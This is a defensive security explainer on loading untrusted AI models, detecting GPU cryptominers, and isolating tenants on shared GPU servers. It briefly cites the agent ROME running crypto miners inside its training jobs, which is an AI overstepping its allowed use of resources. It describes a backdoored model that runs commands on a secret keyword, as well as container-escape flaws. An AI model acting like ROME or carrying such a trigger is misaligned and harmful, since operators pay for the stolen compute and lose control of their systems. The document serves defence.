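A safetensors file has three parts: a number giving the length of the description, the description itself, and the raw numbers. Take a tiny file with one block of weights, called "bias", that contains three numbers of four bytes each. Its description is one line of JSON:

```json
{"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}
```

This line gives the block's name, the type of number (32-bit), how many there are, and where they start and end in the last part of the file.

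| Part | Length | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The number 58 |
| Description | 58 bytes | The line of JSON above |
| Raw numbers | 12 bytes | Three numbers of four bytes each |

The loader reads the first eight bytes, which give the length of the description as 58 bytes. It reads the description and checks that it makes sense. Three four-byte numbers need 12 bytes, which matches the positions given, and the file ends exactly where it should. The loader then copies the numbers into memory under the name "bias".

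None of these steps looks up a function named in the file. If someone changed the name "bias" to "print", the loader would create a block of weights called "print". If they changed the number type to "print", it would report an error, because it accepts only a fixed set of types. Keras, by contrast, ran some of the functions named in its JSON descriptions.

The loader can still have bugs. A crafted file might give a huge length for its description, and a loader that doesn't check the length could run out of memory. The safetensors library prevents this by setting a maximum length. Independent auditors, including Trail of Bits in 2023, have examined the library, and *PickleBall* calls the format secure on that basis.

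A repository that has safetensors weights may also contain less safe files. *PickleBall* found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file containing the training settings. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy of the weights next to the safetensors version. Users of the Transformers library who want only the safetensors weights should set `use_safetensors=True`, which makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file instead of falling back on the pickle. The repository's Python code and chat template remain a risk even with this option.

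The safetensors format doesn't protect against altered weights, because it can store any numbers. An attacker can train a model to give bad advice or write insecure code and save it as a valid safetensors file. If the model controls an agent with a terminal, as ROME did, its output can lead to harmful commands.

### Converting a pickle model

Someone who needs a model that exists only as a pickle can convert it to safetensors. But a conversion program usually has to load the pickle to get the weights out, which would run any payload inside it. Saving the result in a safer format doesn't undo what the payload has already done.

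The first attempt should therefore use an up-to-date version of PyTorch with `weights_only=True`. If that works, the program can copy the weights into a new safetensors file without running any unapproved function. If it fails, the user has to find out which function the model needs and why. If unrestricted loading is the only option, they should do it on a temporary machine with no passwords, important data or internet connection, and then delete the machine.

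They should copy only the new safetensors file from that machine. A payload could have changed the weights during conversion, but the new file can't carry the payload's code. Others can then load the new file without taking the original risk, so an organisation only needs to convert each model once.

Conversion also keeps only the weights, so the user needs the model's architecture from a trusted library and may have to save training settings in a separate text file. The user can check the conversion by running a few test inputs through the original model on the isolated machine and comparing its outputs with the converted model's. Matching outputs show that the conversion worked, but not that the original model's outputs can be trusted.

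Using an online service to convert a model moves the risk to that service. In 2024, Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer published a way to hijack the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face. A conversion service has to open pickles from strangers, so it needs strong isolation. It also shouldn't hold keys that would let a hijacker change other people's models.

A safetensors file that a stranger converted from a pickle is safer to load than the original, but it may not contain the same weights. The user has to trust the person who converted it or compare its weights with the original's.

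### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. As with PyPI's attestations, the signature covers a fingerprint of the file. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A fingerprint alone is less useful than a signature. It can reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who replaces a model on a website can usually replace the fingerprint next to it. To forge a signature, the attacker would also need the publisher's secret key.

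Hugging Face lets users sign each change they make to a repository. According to its documentation, a signature guarantees where a file came from but does "**not** guarantee that your file is safe". The documentation suggests that if you know and trust the signer, you can fairly safely trust the file.

That advice works only if the publisher's own systems are secure. Ultralytics' systems were not, and its release job signed the first two malicious packages. A publisher could also unknowingly sign a model built with a colleague's checkpoint that contained a payload. Criminals can make their own keys, so a valid signature from an unknown account shows only that the account's owner signed the file.

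The user also has to get the public key from a reliable source. If it comes from the same repository as the model, an attacker who controls the repository can supply a matching key and signature. A company that regularly uses the same publishers can get their keys once from a separate source, save them, and have its servers reject any model whose signature doesn't match a saved key.

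## Recognising a miner on a busy GPU

Checking a model file won't catch a miner that arrives through a poisoned package, an open Ray dashboard or an agent's own commands. The operator has to find that miner while it runs, and as Szabo and Hadad point out, heavy GPU use looks normal on an AI server. Mining and AI work look alike in the most common GPU reading but differ more in other measurements, and one laboratory test recognised mining more than 98% of the time. In a large data centre, though, even a detector that good would raise far more false alarms than true ones.

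### What the GPU's own readings show

GPU telemetry is the set of measurements a GPU reports about itself. The best known is activity, also called utilisation, which is the share of recent time the GPU spent running at least one kernel. A kernel that runs constantly produces a reading of 100% even if it uses only part of the chip, so a miner and a training run can both produce that figure.

Power draw is more informative than GPU activity. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, ran several programs on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU. One continuously multiplied large matrices, as a stand-in for training, and another repeatedly read the same areas of memory. Activity was about 100% for both, but the first drew 349 watts and the second drew 237, because it spent much of its time waiting for memory.

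GPU mining often waits for memory too. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Ethash, an algorithm that some offshoots of Ethereum still use. Each attempt runs a hash function, reads from 64 random places in a large table, and runs the hash function again. The memory reads take most of the time by design. But *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) notes that Bitcoin mining depends mainly on the processor and Monero mining on memory, so no single power level identifies a miner.

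AI work consists largely of matrix multiplication. Training runs data forwards through the network and then backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Serving a language model needs only the forward pass, but it has two stages that look quite different:

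- While the model reads the prompt, it does many calculations for each byte it fetches from memory, much as in training.
- While it writes the answer, it has to fetch stored data about the conversation for each new piece of text, so memory is the bottleneck.

A chatbot that is writing long answers can therefore resemble a miner in its memory traffic, and memory readings alone can't separate them.

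Changes in GPU activity and power draw over time help somewhat in recognising a miner. Tanana (2024), in *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, found that a miner's activity stayed almost constant, with a standard deviation below 3.1 percentage points, compared with at least 4.7 for most games and 3D programs. Rahman and Tajdari's software treats repeating cycles in power draw as a sign of training, and idle periods and sudden changes in activity as signs of serving.

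| | Mining | Training | Serving a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | One hash function, repeated with different inputs | Matrix multiplication, forwards and backwards | Matrix multiplication, forwards only |
| Usual bottleneck | Memory, for many GPU coins | Calculation | Calculation while reading the prompt, memory while writing the answer |
| Activity over time | Nearly constant | Often in repeating cycles | Rises and falls with requests |

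These are only tendencies. A well-run training job or a popular chatbot that always has requests waiting can also keep a GPU at a steady 100%.

Modern data-centre GPUs have separate units for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Neural networks can use them heavily, but Ethash mining doesn't use them because it involves no matrix multiplication. If a server is supposed to run only AI models, high GPU activity with almost no tensor-core use is suspicious. Rendering and physics simulations can look the same, as can AI programs that run on the GPU's ordinary cores. The check would also fail for a coin whose proof of work consisted of matrix multiplication.

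### Processes and job records

A GPU miner needs a program running on the host. NVIDIA's management tool lists the processes using each GPU, and an administrator can compare that list with the programs that should be there. A familiar name is weak evidence that a process is legitimate, since the Ray attackers named their miners after system services.

On a busy GPU server, it helps to know which process started which. A model server normally starts copies of itself or a few known helpers. If it starts a shell, which starts a download tool and then an unfamiliar program, there is rarely an innocent explanation. When the shell exits, Linux gives the miner a new parent, usually the system's first process, and a process list taken an hour later may show no link to the model server, so the operator needs software that records each process as it starts.

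*CryptoGuard* (2025) looks at system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A cloud has too many processes to examine each one closely, so *CryptoGuard* first uses the overall mix of calls to pick out suspicious machines. It then looks for the mining process or container on those machines.

On a shared cluster, a scheduler records who submitted each job and which GPUs it received. A busy GPU with no assigned job is a strong warning sign. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021) combines such records with GPU measurements, partly to help researchers develop ways to detect jobs that break a cluster's rules.

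A job record can't reveal a miner that runs inside an approved job. For example, the scheduler would have listed ROME's mining episodes as training. The person who submits the job may also be the miner. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) mentions researchers who were caught in 2014 mining on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. The paper's method learns each program's usual power pattern and flags jobs that don't fit.

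This approach needs good examples of normal work. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provides 3,430 labelled jobs with more than 17,000 GPU recordings. All the jobs run neural networks, so they can be used to train software to recognise AI work but not to test how well it would recognise a miner.

### Traffic to a mining pool

Most miners have to connect to a pool, usually through a protocol called Stratum. The miner and pool keep exchanging small messages over a connection that can last for days. Encryption hides the content of the messages but not their size, order or timing.

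*MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used these patterns to monitor a university's internet connection for ten months. It found connections to 105 mining pools before the commercial security products running alongside it had blocked them. About 18% of these connections were encrypted.

Other software also exchanges small, regular messages, so the system runs further checks on the traffic it flags. It discards obvious mistakes, looks at which machines contacted the same address, and then contacts the suspected pool to see whether it responds like a mining pool. These checks automatically removed over 99.3% of the false alarms. Nobody had labelled the campus traffic in advance, so the researchers can't know how many miners the system missed.

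Pool traffic is a particularly good signal on a training server, which rarely needs a long-lived connection to an unknown outside address. At Alibaba, firewall alerts first led the team to the mining. But the traffic doesn't reveal whether the miner uses the CPU or the GPU, and a monitor at the edge of the network may detect only a relay instead of the pool.

### Experiments on real miners

*MagTracer* is the most thorough of the experiments. Xiao and colleagues attached a three-dollar magnetic sensor to the outside of a computer. The current that feeds a GPU creates a magnetic field that changes with the current. A mining GPU starts its hashes in large batches, so the field rises and falls at a regular rate, which was about 1,500 times a second on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card. The card computes 32 million Ethash hashes a second, which would mean batches of about 21,000. The signal vanished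 when the researchers removed either the hash calculations or the memory reads from the mining program.

The tests covered 14 gaming cards and used 18,998 recordings of mining and 57,820 of other work, each about a second long. The other work was 80 tasks, including games, image processing and neural-network training, and 36 of them kept the GPU more than 99% busy. The system recognised 98.6% of the mining recordings on average, and its false-alarm rate was below 0.7% on every card. Most of the mining used Ethash. On the GTX 1080 Ti, the system also recognised at least 98% of recordings for each of six coins, including Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Zano.

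This is good evidence that a sensitive enough instrument can detect mining on a busy GPU. The main test was easier than real use would be, because the system was trained and tested on the same cards and tasks. When the researchers trained it on only one card, it caught an average of 83.3% of the mining on the other 13, and 49% on the worst of them.

The researchers also ran the miner alongside 16 other programs, three of which trained neural networks. Detection stayed above 96.5% as long as the miner kept more than about a fifth of its normal speed, but fell below 50% when demanding games and graphics programs slowed the miner further. In a separate test, the miner paused at intervals. Detection stayed above 81% until the miner was idle more than three-quarters of the time, which would cut its income to less than a quarter of the usual amount.

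Ordinary GPU telemetry is too slow to reproduce this result. Detecting a signal that repeats 1,500 times a second requires more than 3,000 readings a second. The magnetic sensor took 38,400, while a GPU's built-in power sensor gives about 100. An operator would have to fit magnetic sensors to every server. Xiao and colleagues have not tested them on machines with several GPUs.

Tanana used only ordinary GPU readings from one gaming card, an RTX 3060. His program looked for processes that filled the GPU's memory and kept the GPU steadily busy. It caught eight of ten XMRig configurations, whose coins he doesn't name, and missed two that varied their load. It also wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark. With only five programs tested, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Tanana didn't run a miner beside AI training and says it is unclear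 whether his method would work there. It would probably do badly, because model-serving programs often reserve most of the GPU's memory too.

Rahman and Tajdari's study comes closest to the conditions of a real AI data centre. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, including the A100, H100 and B200, and took nine basic readings once a second. Of these runs, 867 were training models, 352 were serving them, and 185 were doing other work, including 36 that were mining. Their software detected whether a GPU was training a model with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

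That accuracy doesn't measure how well the software finds miners, because "not training" counts as the correct label for both a miner and a chatbot. The version intended for deployment starts by checking whether the work is AI at all, which is much closer to what an operator looking for miners needs. But the headline figure doesn't show how many of the 36 mining runs that step would identify.

CPU measurements alone are not enough to detect a miner running on the GPU. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023) reports 96% accuracy using the CPU's internal counters, but the method failed when the miner ran on the GPU. Adding GPU readings raised accuracy to 99.86%.

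Benda and colleagues report a very different signature for mining, with high clock speeds and 87 watts of power but 0% activity. It isn't a reliable sign of mining, because their "miner" was a stand-in that ran the same matrix multiplication as their training program and computed no hashes. Real miners kept the GPU about 92% busy in Tanana's tests. High clock speeds with 0% activity look more like a program that has opened the GPU and is waiting for work. Benda and colleagues' model-serving program also showed 0% activity, which suggests that their readings missed some of the work.

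Tensor-core use may be the most useful GPU reading on a server that runs only AI, but none of these experiments tested it on a real miner. NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software can already measure it.

### What cloud providers inspect

Google's detector examines a customer's virtual machine from outside, through the software that runs the machine. According to Google Cloud, it checks program names, each process's CPU use, the CPU's performance counters and the contents of memory, and compares them with known mining programs. It raises one alert, described in Google Cloud's *Execution*, when it finds constants in memory that proof-of-work programs use.

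The list contains no GPU measurement. The detector might still find a GPU miner, because the miner's host program is in ordinary memory, but only if that program matches a known pattern. It scans each machine at startup and then every 30 minutes, so it could miss a miner that ran for ten minutes inside an agent's task. It can't scan machines with encrypted memory or Arm processors, which some of NVIDIA's newer AI servers use.

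Amazon's GuardDuty concentrates on connections and accounts. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the service examines network records, requests for domain names linked to mining, and suspicious account activity. Customers can also add a small program that monitors processes, but one of the mining alerts in AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* still depends on a process contacting an address associated with cryptocurrency.

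Microsoft and Intel's joint miner detector relies mainly on signals from the CPU. Given how CPU counters performed in the 2023 experiment, it should work better on Monero miners than on GPU miners. The GPU alerts in Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure VM extensions* cover suspicious installations of GPU software, including attempts on machines that have no GPU, and may reveal that someone is preparing to mine.

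None of these descriptions mentions GPU activity, power draw or tensor-core use, so Szabo and Hadad's complaint that security tools neglect the GPU is fair. Customers who want these signals should plan to collect them themselves.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a day and five of them are mining. Its detector catches 99% of miners and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs. On most days it will find all five miners, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one in 20 alerts will be correct.

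A second signal can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's:

| Test | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 4.95 | 99.95 | 4.7% |
| Two independent signals that must agree | 4.90 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Two signals that must agree, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.90 | 49.98 | 8.9% |

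If two signals were independent, the second would wrongly flag only 1% of the harmless jobs that the first wrongly flagged. GPU readings are rarely independent. A physics simulation may keep the GPU steadily busy, draw constant power, heat the chip and leave the tensor cores idle, so four readings would look suspicious for the same harmless reason. Several signals can also miss the same miner, because slowing it down lowers activity, power and temperature together.

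Signals from different sources are more reliable together than signals from the same source. For example, a GPU reading and a reply from a suspected mining pool are unlikely to both be wrong about the same job. They aren't fully independent, though, since an authorised test of mining software would trigger both.

The published detectors do worse than the example. On the same 10,000 jobs, Tanana's detector, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, would give an operator four true alerts and about 2,000 false ones. *MagTracer* had an average false-alarm rate of 0.31% per one-second recording, so if it checked continuously, it would raise about 270 false alarms a day on a single GPU. Requiring several alerts in a row would reduce that number, except when a harmless program keeps producing the same misleading pattern.

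Operators can make miners easier to recognise by giving each server a narrow purpose. If a machine should run only one model-serving program, they can investigate every other process that uses its GPU. This approach doesn't work on a university cluster that accepts almost any research program.

### What to do after finding a miner

A miner is evidence that someone could run programs of their choice on the machine. The same access would usually let them read its passwords and keys, open a reverse shell or replace its models. AWS advises customers who see unexpected mining activity to assume the machine is compromised. An employee may turn out to be mining against the rules, but the operator can't know that at the start.

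In a cloud account, the attacker may have access to much more than the machine that is mining. Microsoft describes an attack in which the intruder explored the customer's cloud resources and raised the limit on virtual machines before creating machine-learning clusters to mine on. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* reports a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and used stolen account credentials. Intruders who get into an account tend to create many machines at once, according to Microsoft, so an operator who finds one miner should look for others.

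The order of the response matters:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Block its connections from outside, through the cloud provider's controls or the network equipment, and stop the scheduler from sending it jobs. Leave it running, because shutting it down erases its memory. If the attacker deleted the miner's file after starting it, memory may hold the only copy.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the memory and disk, and save the lists of processes, GPU processes and connections. Keep the job records, the account logs, the model files and the exact package versions, since any of them may show how the miner arrived. Store the copies on another system.
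3. **Replace credentials.** From a clean machine, cancel every password, key and token that the compromised one could read, then issue new ones. Check the logs for what the old ones did. If the attacker is already using stolen account keys, cancel those immediately, before copying anything, because isolating one machine won't stop someone who can create others.
4. **Rebuild.** Start from a clean system image and don't try to remove the miner from the old one. Find out how it got in first, or the new machine may load the same model or package and start mining again. Where possible, restore weights from safetensors files and not from pickle checkpoints saved on the compromised machine.

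## Running an untrusted model on shared GPU servers

A company that runs models for its customers has to run strangers' code on its own servers. Customers often share machines, so a malicious model can harm people who never loaded it. In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested two such services, Hugging Face and Replicate, by uploading models that ran Wiz's own commands. On both, Wiz reached systems that other customers depended on.

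### What Wiz reached at Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets visitors try many models on its servers without downloading them. Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2 as a pickle file and sent the model a question. When the server loaded the file, malicious code in it opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face's scanner could label such a file as dangerous, but the service would still run it.

The model was in a container on a rented Amazon server. A local service on these servers gives programs temporary credentials that identify the machine, and it also answered requests from inside the container. Wiz used these credentials to list every container in the cluster and to obtain secrets that would have let it move further. Wiz writes that it could have reached other customers' models, but it doesn't describe opening any.

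Wiz's detailed account describes no break through the container's boundary, although its introduction mentions "container escape techniques". Code in the container could request credentials that it should never have had, so a stronger container would not have helped.

Wiz also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts small applications. Running applications were well isolated, but during the build, Wiz's code could reach a store of finished container images shared by many customers and overwrite any of them. An attacker could have used this access to put a miner into other people's applications.

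Wiz advised Hugging Face to block containers from reaching the credential service and to require a login for the image store. In a post, Hugging Face confirmed that the tests had exposed shortcomings in its sandboxes, and said it had resolved all the issues and separated the areas where models run. It decided against banning pickle, which many people still used for low-risk work, but didn't rule out ending support later. Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer, so both companies had a commercial interest in how the findings were presented.

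### A shared network at Replicate

Replicate's customers upload a whole container with the model and its code inside, so an attacker doesn't need a pickle file. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a better-defended service, where the researchers' container had no credentials for the cluster and no special rights over the host.

Wiz's container shared a network with a second container, which held a trusted program that passed requests to the model. That program had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of requests from many customers. The queue required a password, which Wiz didn't have, but the trusted program had already logged in. Wiz's container had permission to read and create raw network traffic, and Wiz used that permission to send its own commands over the existing connection.

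Wiz then used a second account of its own as the victim. It intercepted a request from that account, read the prompt and the model's output, and showed that it could change the output. A criminal could have done the same to paying customers, whose prompts may include personal or company data.

Replicate's account agrees with Wiz's. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) explains that the company knew it needed to encrypt this traffic, but put this off because it thought the isolation between containers gave it more time. It had overlooked the shared network.

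Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate started working on encryption, but Wiz suggested a quicker fix, removing the containers' permission to handle raw traffic. Replicate removed that permission on 2 February, within a day of the suggestion, and had encrypted all internal traffic from the model containers by 20 February. Replicate found no evidence that anyone else had discovered or exploited the flaw.

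### What each layer shares with the host

Every way of isolating a program leaves it sharing something with the host. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, which programs use through system calls.

| Layer | What the untrusted code has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Its memory | The kernel, the GPU driver, and all files and connections open to its account |
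| Container | Its memory and a separate view of files, processes and usually the network | The kernel and the GPU driver |
| Container with gVisor | The same, and a substitute kernel that handles most system calls | Part of the kernel, and the GPU driver |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | A complete operating system, a GPU driver and the GPU | The hypervisor, which divides the physical machine, and the rest of the hardware |

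A Linux feature called namespaces gives each container its own view of the system. Rapid7's *Kubernetes Namespaces Are Not as Secure as You Think* (2021) describes this feature as fairly secure. Kubernetes also has "namespaces", but they are very different, and an operator who confuses the two could overestimate the isolation.

A bug in the shared kernel can let code escape a container. In June 2026, iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reported CISA's warning that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw published four years earlier. The tools that start containers can also have bugs. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three in runC, a component of the widely used container software Docker, though no attacks using them were known at the time.

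gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. It runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, so the container can't reach many of the host kernel's bugs. But the GPU's driver is still on the host, and gVisor has to forward some requests to it.

A virtual machine with its own GPU has its own copy of the driver, so an attacker who exploits a driver bug there gains control only of the virtual machine they were already using. This is a considerable advantage because GPU drivers have many bugs. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software, 98 of them in the display driver, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). NVIDIA rated 63 of the driver flaws high severity.

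Some providers use NVIDIA's vGPU software to divide one GPU among several virtual machines, so tenants share the software that manages the division. NVIDIA's September disclosures included a critical flaw in vGPU software, and TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports two flaws in the managing software from another round of fixes.

Separate virtual machines may not be enough to protect customers from each other if the machines share the systems that control them. Microsoft's Azure Container Instances gave each customer's containers a dedicated virtual machine, but researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way for one customer to attack others. The attack was possible because the machines were in the same Kubernetes cluster.

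A program can also attack the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, it accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells change. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* recommended error-correcting memory (ECC) against three such attacks on GPUs, although ECC reduces the available memory and speed. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* reported in August 2026 that a newer attack, GPUThor, defeated ECC on workstation cards and gave its developers full control of a host with an RTX A6000. The result doesn't necessarily apply to data-centre GPUs such as the A100, which use a different type of memory from the A6000's GDDR6.

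### Why GPUs make containers weaker

A container normally can't use the host's devices. To give it a GPU, software on the host has to add the GPU's device files and driver libraries as the container starts. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit does this with administrator rights on the host, before all the container's restrictions are in place. It also has to work with files from the container image, which an attacker may have written. Wiz found two serious flaws in the toolkit, and NVIDIA disclosed a similar one in 2026.

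The first, CVE-2024-0132, was a "time-of-check to time-of-use" error, in which a program checks something and later uses it on the assumption that nothing has changed. For example, a program might confirm that "notes.txt" is a harmless file in a user's folder. If the user replaces it with a link to someone else's file before the program opens it, the program opens that file instead.

The toolkit made this mistake with files from the container image. Wiz made it attach the host's entire file system to a container, then used that access to take full control of the host. On some cloud services, the flaw exposed a whole cluster shared by several customers. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) shows an escape at the hosting company DigitalOcean, which worked with Wiz on a fix.

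Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024 and estimated that it affected more than 35% of cloud environments. That figure includes companies that run only their own images, which faced less risk. NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 on 26 September, but it only partly fixed the flaw. Version 1.17.4 fixed the rest, which NVIDIA tracks separately as CVE-2025-23359.

gVisor was affected too, because the toolkit did its work on the host, outside the kernel that gVisor provides. Wiz's method of taking over the host needed changes on some Linux systems with gVisor, so gVisor still made the attack harder. Ben Sasson and Riancho still recommend it, along with virtual machines, and it remains useful against kernel bugs.

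The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. One of the toolkit's helper programs ran with administrator rights on the host but inherited environment variables from the container image. An attacker could set one of these variables to make the helper load code from the image. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator* (2025) classifies this as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for its code in a place an attacker controls.

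Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity of 9.0 out of 10, while Cybersecurity Help rates every flaw in its bulletin medium or lower and treats the attacker as a local user. On a service that runs anyone's containers, every customer is in effect a local user, so the higher score seems more appropriate there. Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the helper.

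Operators could avoid the first flaw by using CDI, a newer way of connecting devices to containers, but doing so could expose them to the second. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the second flaw affected only systems that used CDI.

| Flaw | Type of error | Toolkit versions affected | Complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Check, then use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.17.4, after an incomplete fix in 1.16.2 |
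| CVE-2025-23266 | Privileged helper accepts settings from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Check, then use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The third flaw was another error of the first type. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5 and offers no workaround, so operators had to update. NVIDIA disclosed and patched the flaw on 1 July 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260*. Users who get the toolkit through their Linux supplier may have waited longer. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) announced the fix for Amazon Linux on 20 July.

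After its first two discoveries, Wiz concluded that a service should separate tenants with at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtualisation. The 2026 flaw supports this advice, because it shows that an operator who quickly patches each known flaw can still be exposed to the next.

### One job from download to deletion

Suppose a company wants to test a model from an unknown uploader for half an hour. The company assumes that the model may be malicious and that one of the company's defences may fail.

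A small machine without a GPU downloads an exact version of the model, records its fingerprint and scans it. This machine needs internet access, but it holds no passwords and never loads the model. If the file passes, the machine copies it to internal storage that the GPU server can read but not change. The GPU server then doesn't need to contact Hugging Face, so a payload can't fetch more malware over that connection the way the VShell files did.

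The company then starts a new virtual machine with its own GPU and loads the model there, using a restricted loader if the format needs one. The loading program runs under an account without administrator rights. It has no login keys and no passwords in its environment variables.

The machine should also have no cloud identity, since Wiz exploited one at Hugging Face. If a server needs an identity for another purpose, the operator can block containers from requesting it. Wiz recommends a setting that limits how many network steps the credential service's replies can travel. With a limit of one, a reply reaches the server but normally not a container behind the server's internal network. The setting may not stop a container that uses the host's network directly, so having no identity is safer.

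Some program still has to send the model its test questions and collect the answers. As Replicate's experience showed, this program shouldn't share a network with the model or hold a key to other customers' requests. It can use a key that works only for this job and expires when the job ends. The company should save the answers as plain text, not pickle, because a pickle file could carry malicious code back into the company's own systems.

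A firewall outside the virtual machine blocks all outgoing connections. One inside the machine would be weaker, because an attacker with administrator rights there could switch it off. The firewall should block DNS lookups and connections to internal systems as well as to the internet. NSA and CISA's *Implement Network Segmentation and Encryption in Cloud Environments* (2024) distinguishes customers' connections to a cloud from traffic between services inside it. Replicate had encrypted everything that crossed the public internet, but Wiz got in through the internal traffic.

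The scheduler stops the job after 30 minutes, finished or not, and the project's quota allows one GPU. At $4 an hour for an A100, the most a miner could waste is $2. If the account allowed 100 GPUs and an attacker used all of them for a 60-hour weekend, the bill would be $24,000. A billing alert doesn't prevent this, because it may arrive hours late and doesn't stop any machines. The job must also have no permission to raise its own quota, or an intruder could raise the limit first, as Microsoft saw happen in one mining attack.

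When the test ends, the company deletes the virtual machine and its disk, along with any scheduled task or login key that a payload left behind. The provider should reset the GPU and clear its memory before giving it to another tenant. The company keeps the answers and the logs, which it stored on another system throughout the test.

### What a miner or reverse shell loses

Blocking outgoing connections cuts a miner off from its pool, although the payload can still run. A miner working alone also needs a connection to receive the latest block and announce a new one before another miner does. Without a connection, a miner can keep calculating hashes until the job ends, but it earns nothing.

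A reverse shell is useless if it can't reach the attacker, so Wiz's first attack on Hugging Face would have failed at this point.

Wiz also made a version of its model that didn't need a reverse shell. It answered ordinary questions normally, but when a prompt contained a secret keyword, it ran a command and returned the result as its answer. An outbound filter wouldn't stop this, because the commands and results travel as prompts and answers, which an operator can't block without closing the service. The attacker's access would be much less useful if the machine had no credentials, couldn't reach other tenants and had only half an hour left before shutdown.

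A payload could also delete files or give false answers to the people using the model without any instructions from outside. For these problems, read-only storage and a short-lived machine matter more than the firewall.

### Where these limits fall short

Most training jobs need some outside connections, such as to sites that provide software packages or datasets or a service that records results, so operators approve certain sites. If strangers can also post on an approved site, an attacker can use it to pass files or messages, as happened with the VShell malware on Hugging Face. A filter that approves a whole site can't distinguish the company's account there from an attacker's.

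An internal copy of the approved packages and models solves much of this problem if jobs can read it but not write to it. Somebody has to maintain the copy, and a poisoned package can still get into it. Waiting before adding new releases would help, as it would have with Ultralytics.

Filters also have bugs. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell, two of its products for running AI agents. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that one flaw let code escape OpenShell's sandbox and another made it possible to bypass OpenShell's network rules. Such flaws are a good reason to enforce the outbound block outside the sandbox as well.

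Usage caps limit waste but don't prevent it. A blocked miner may keep retrying its connection, and a different payload may use the GPU just to cause trouble. A service with 10,000 free accounts, each allowed half an hour on an A100, could lose up to $20,000 to someone who controlled all the accounts. It needs a limit on total spending as well as one for each user.

Isolation also slows jobs down and leaves GPU memory unused. If every job starts on a new machine, that machine must first copy the model from storage. At 2 GB a second, this takes 70 seconds for a 140 GB model, about the size of Llama 3.3. If each tenant gets a whole GPU, a model that needs 8 GB leaves nine-tenths of an 80 GB card unused, so providers are tempted to put several tenants on one GPU.

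The inconvenience may be harder to manage than the cost. A researcher whose job fails because it can't download a package will ask for an exception, and a team that grants too many exceptions ends up with an open network. The approved way to get packages therefore has to be easy, with common packages already available and a quick way to request others.

Some models don't need the full procedure. A company that loads its own safetensors weights with code it has reviewed can reasonably use an ordinary container on a server that only its staff use. A stranger's pickle file, or a repository that needs `trust_remote_code`, should get its own virtual machine. A service that accepts uploads from the public can't tell in advance which customers are malicious, so it should treat every customer as potentially malicious.
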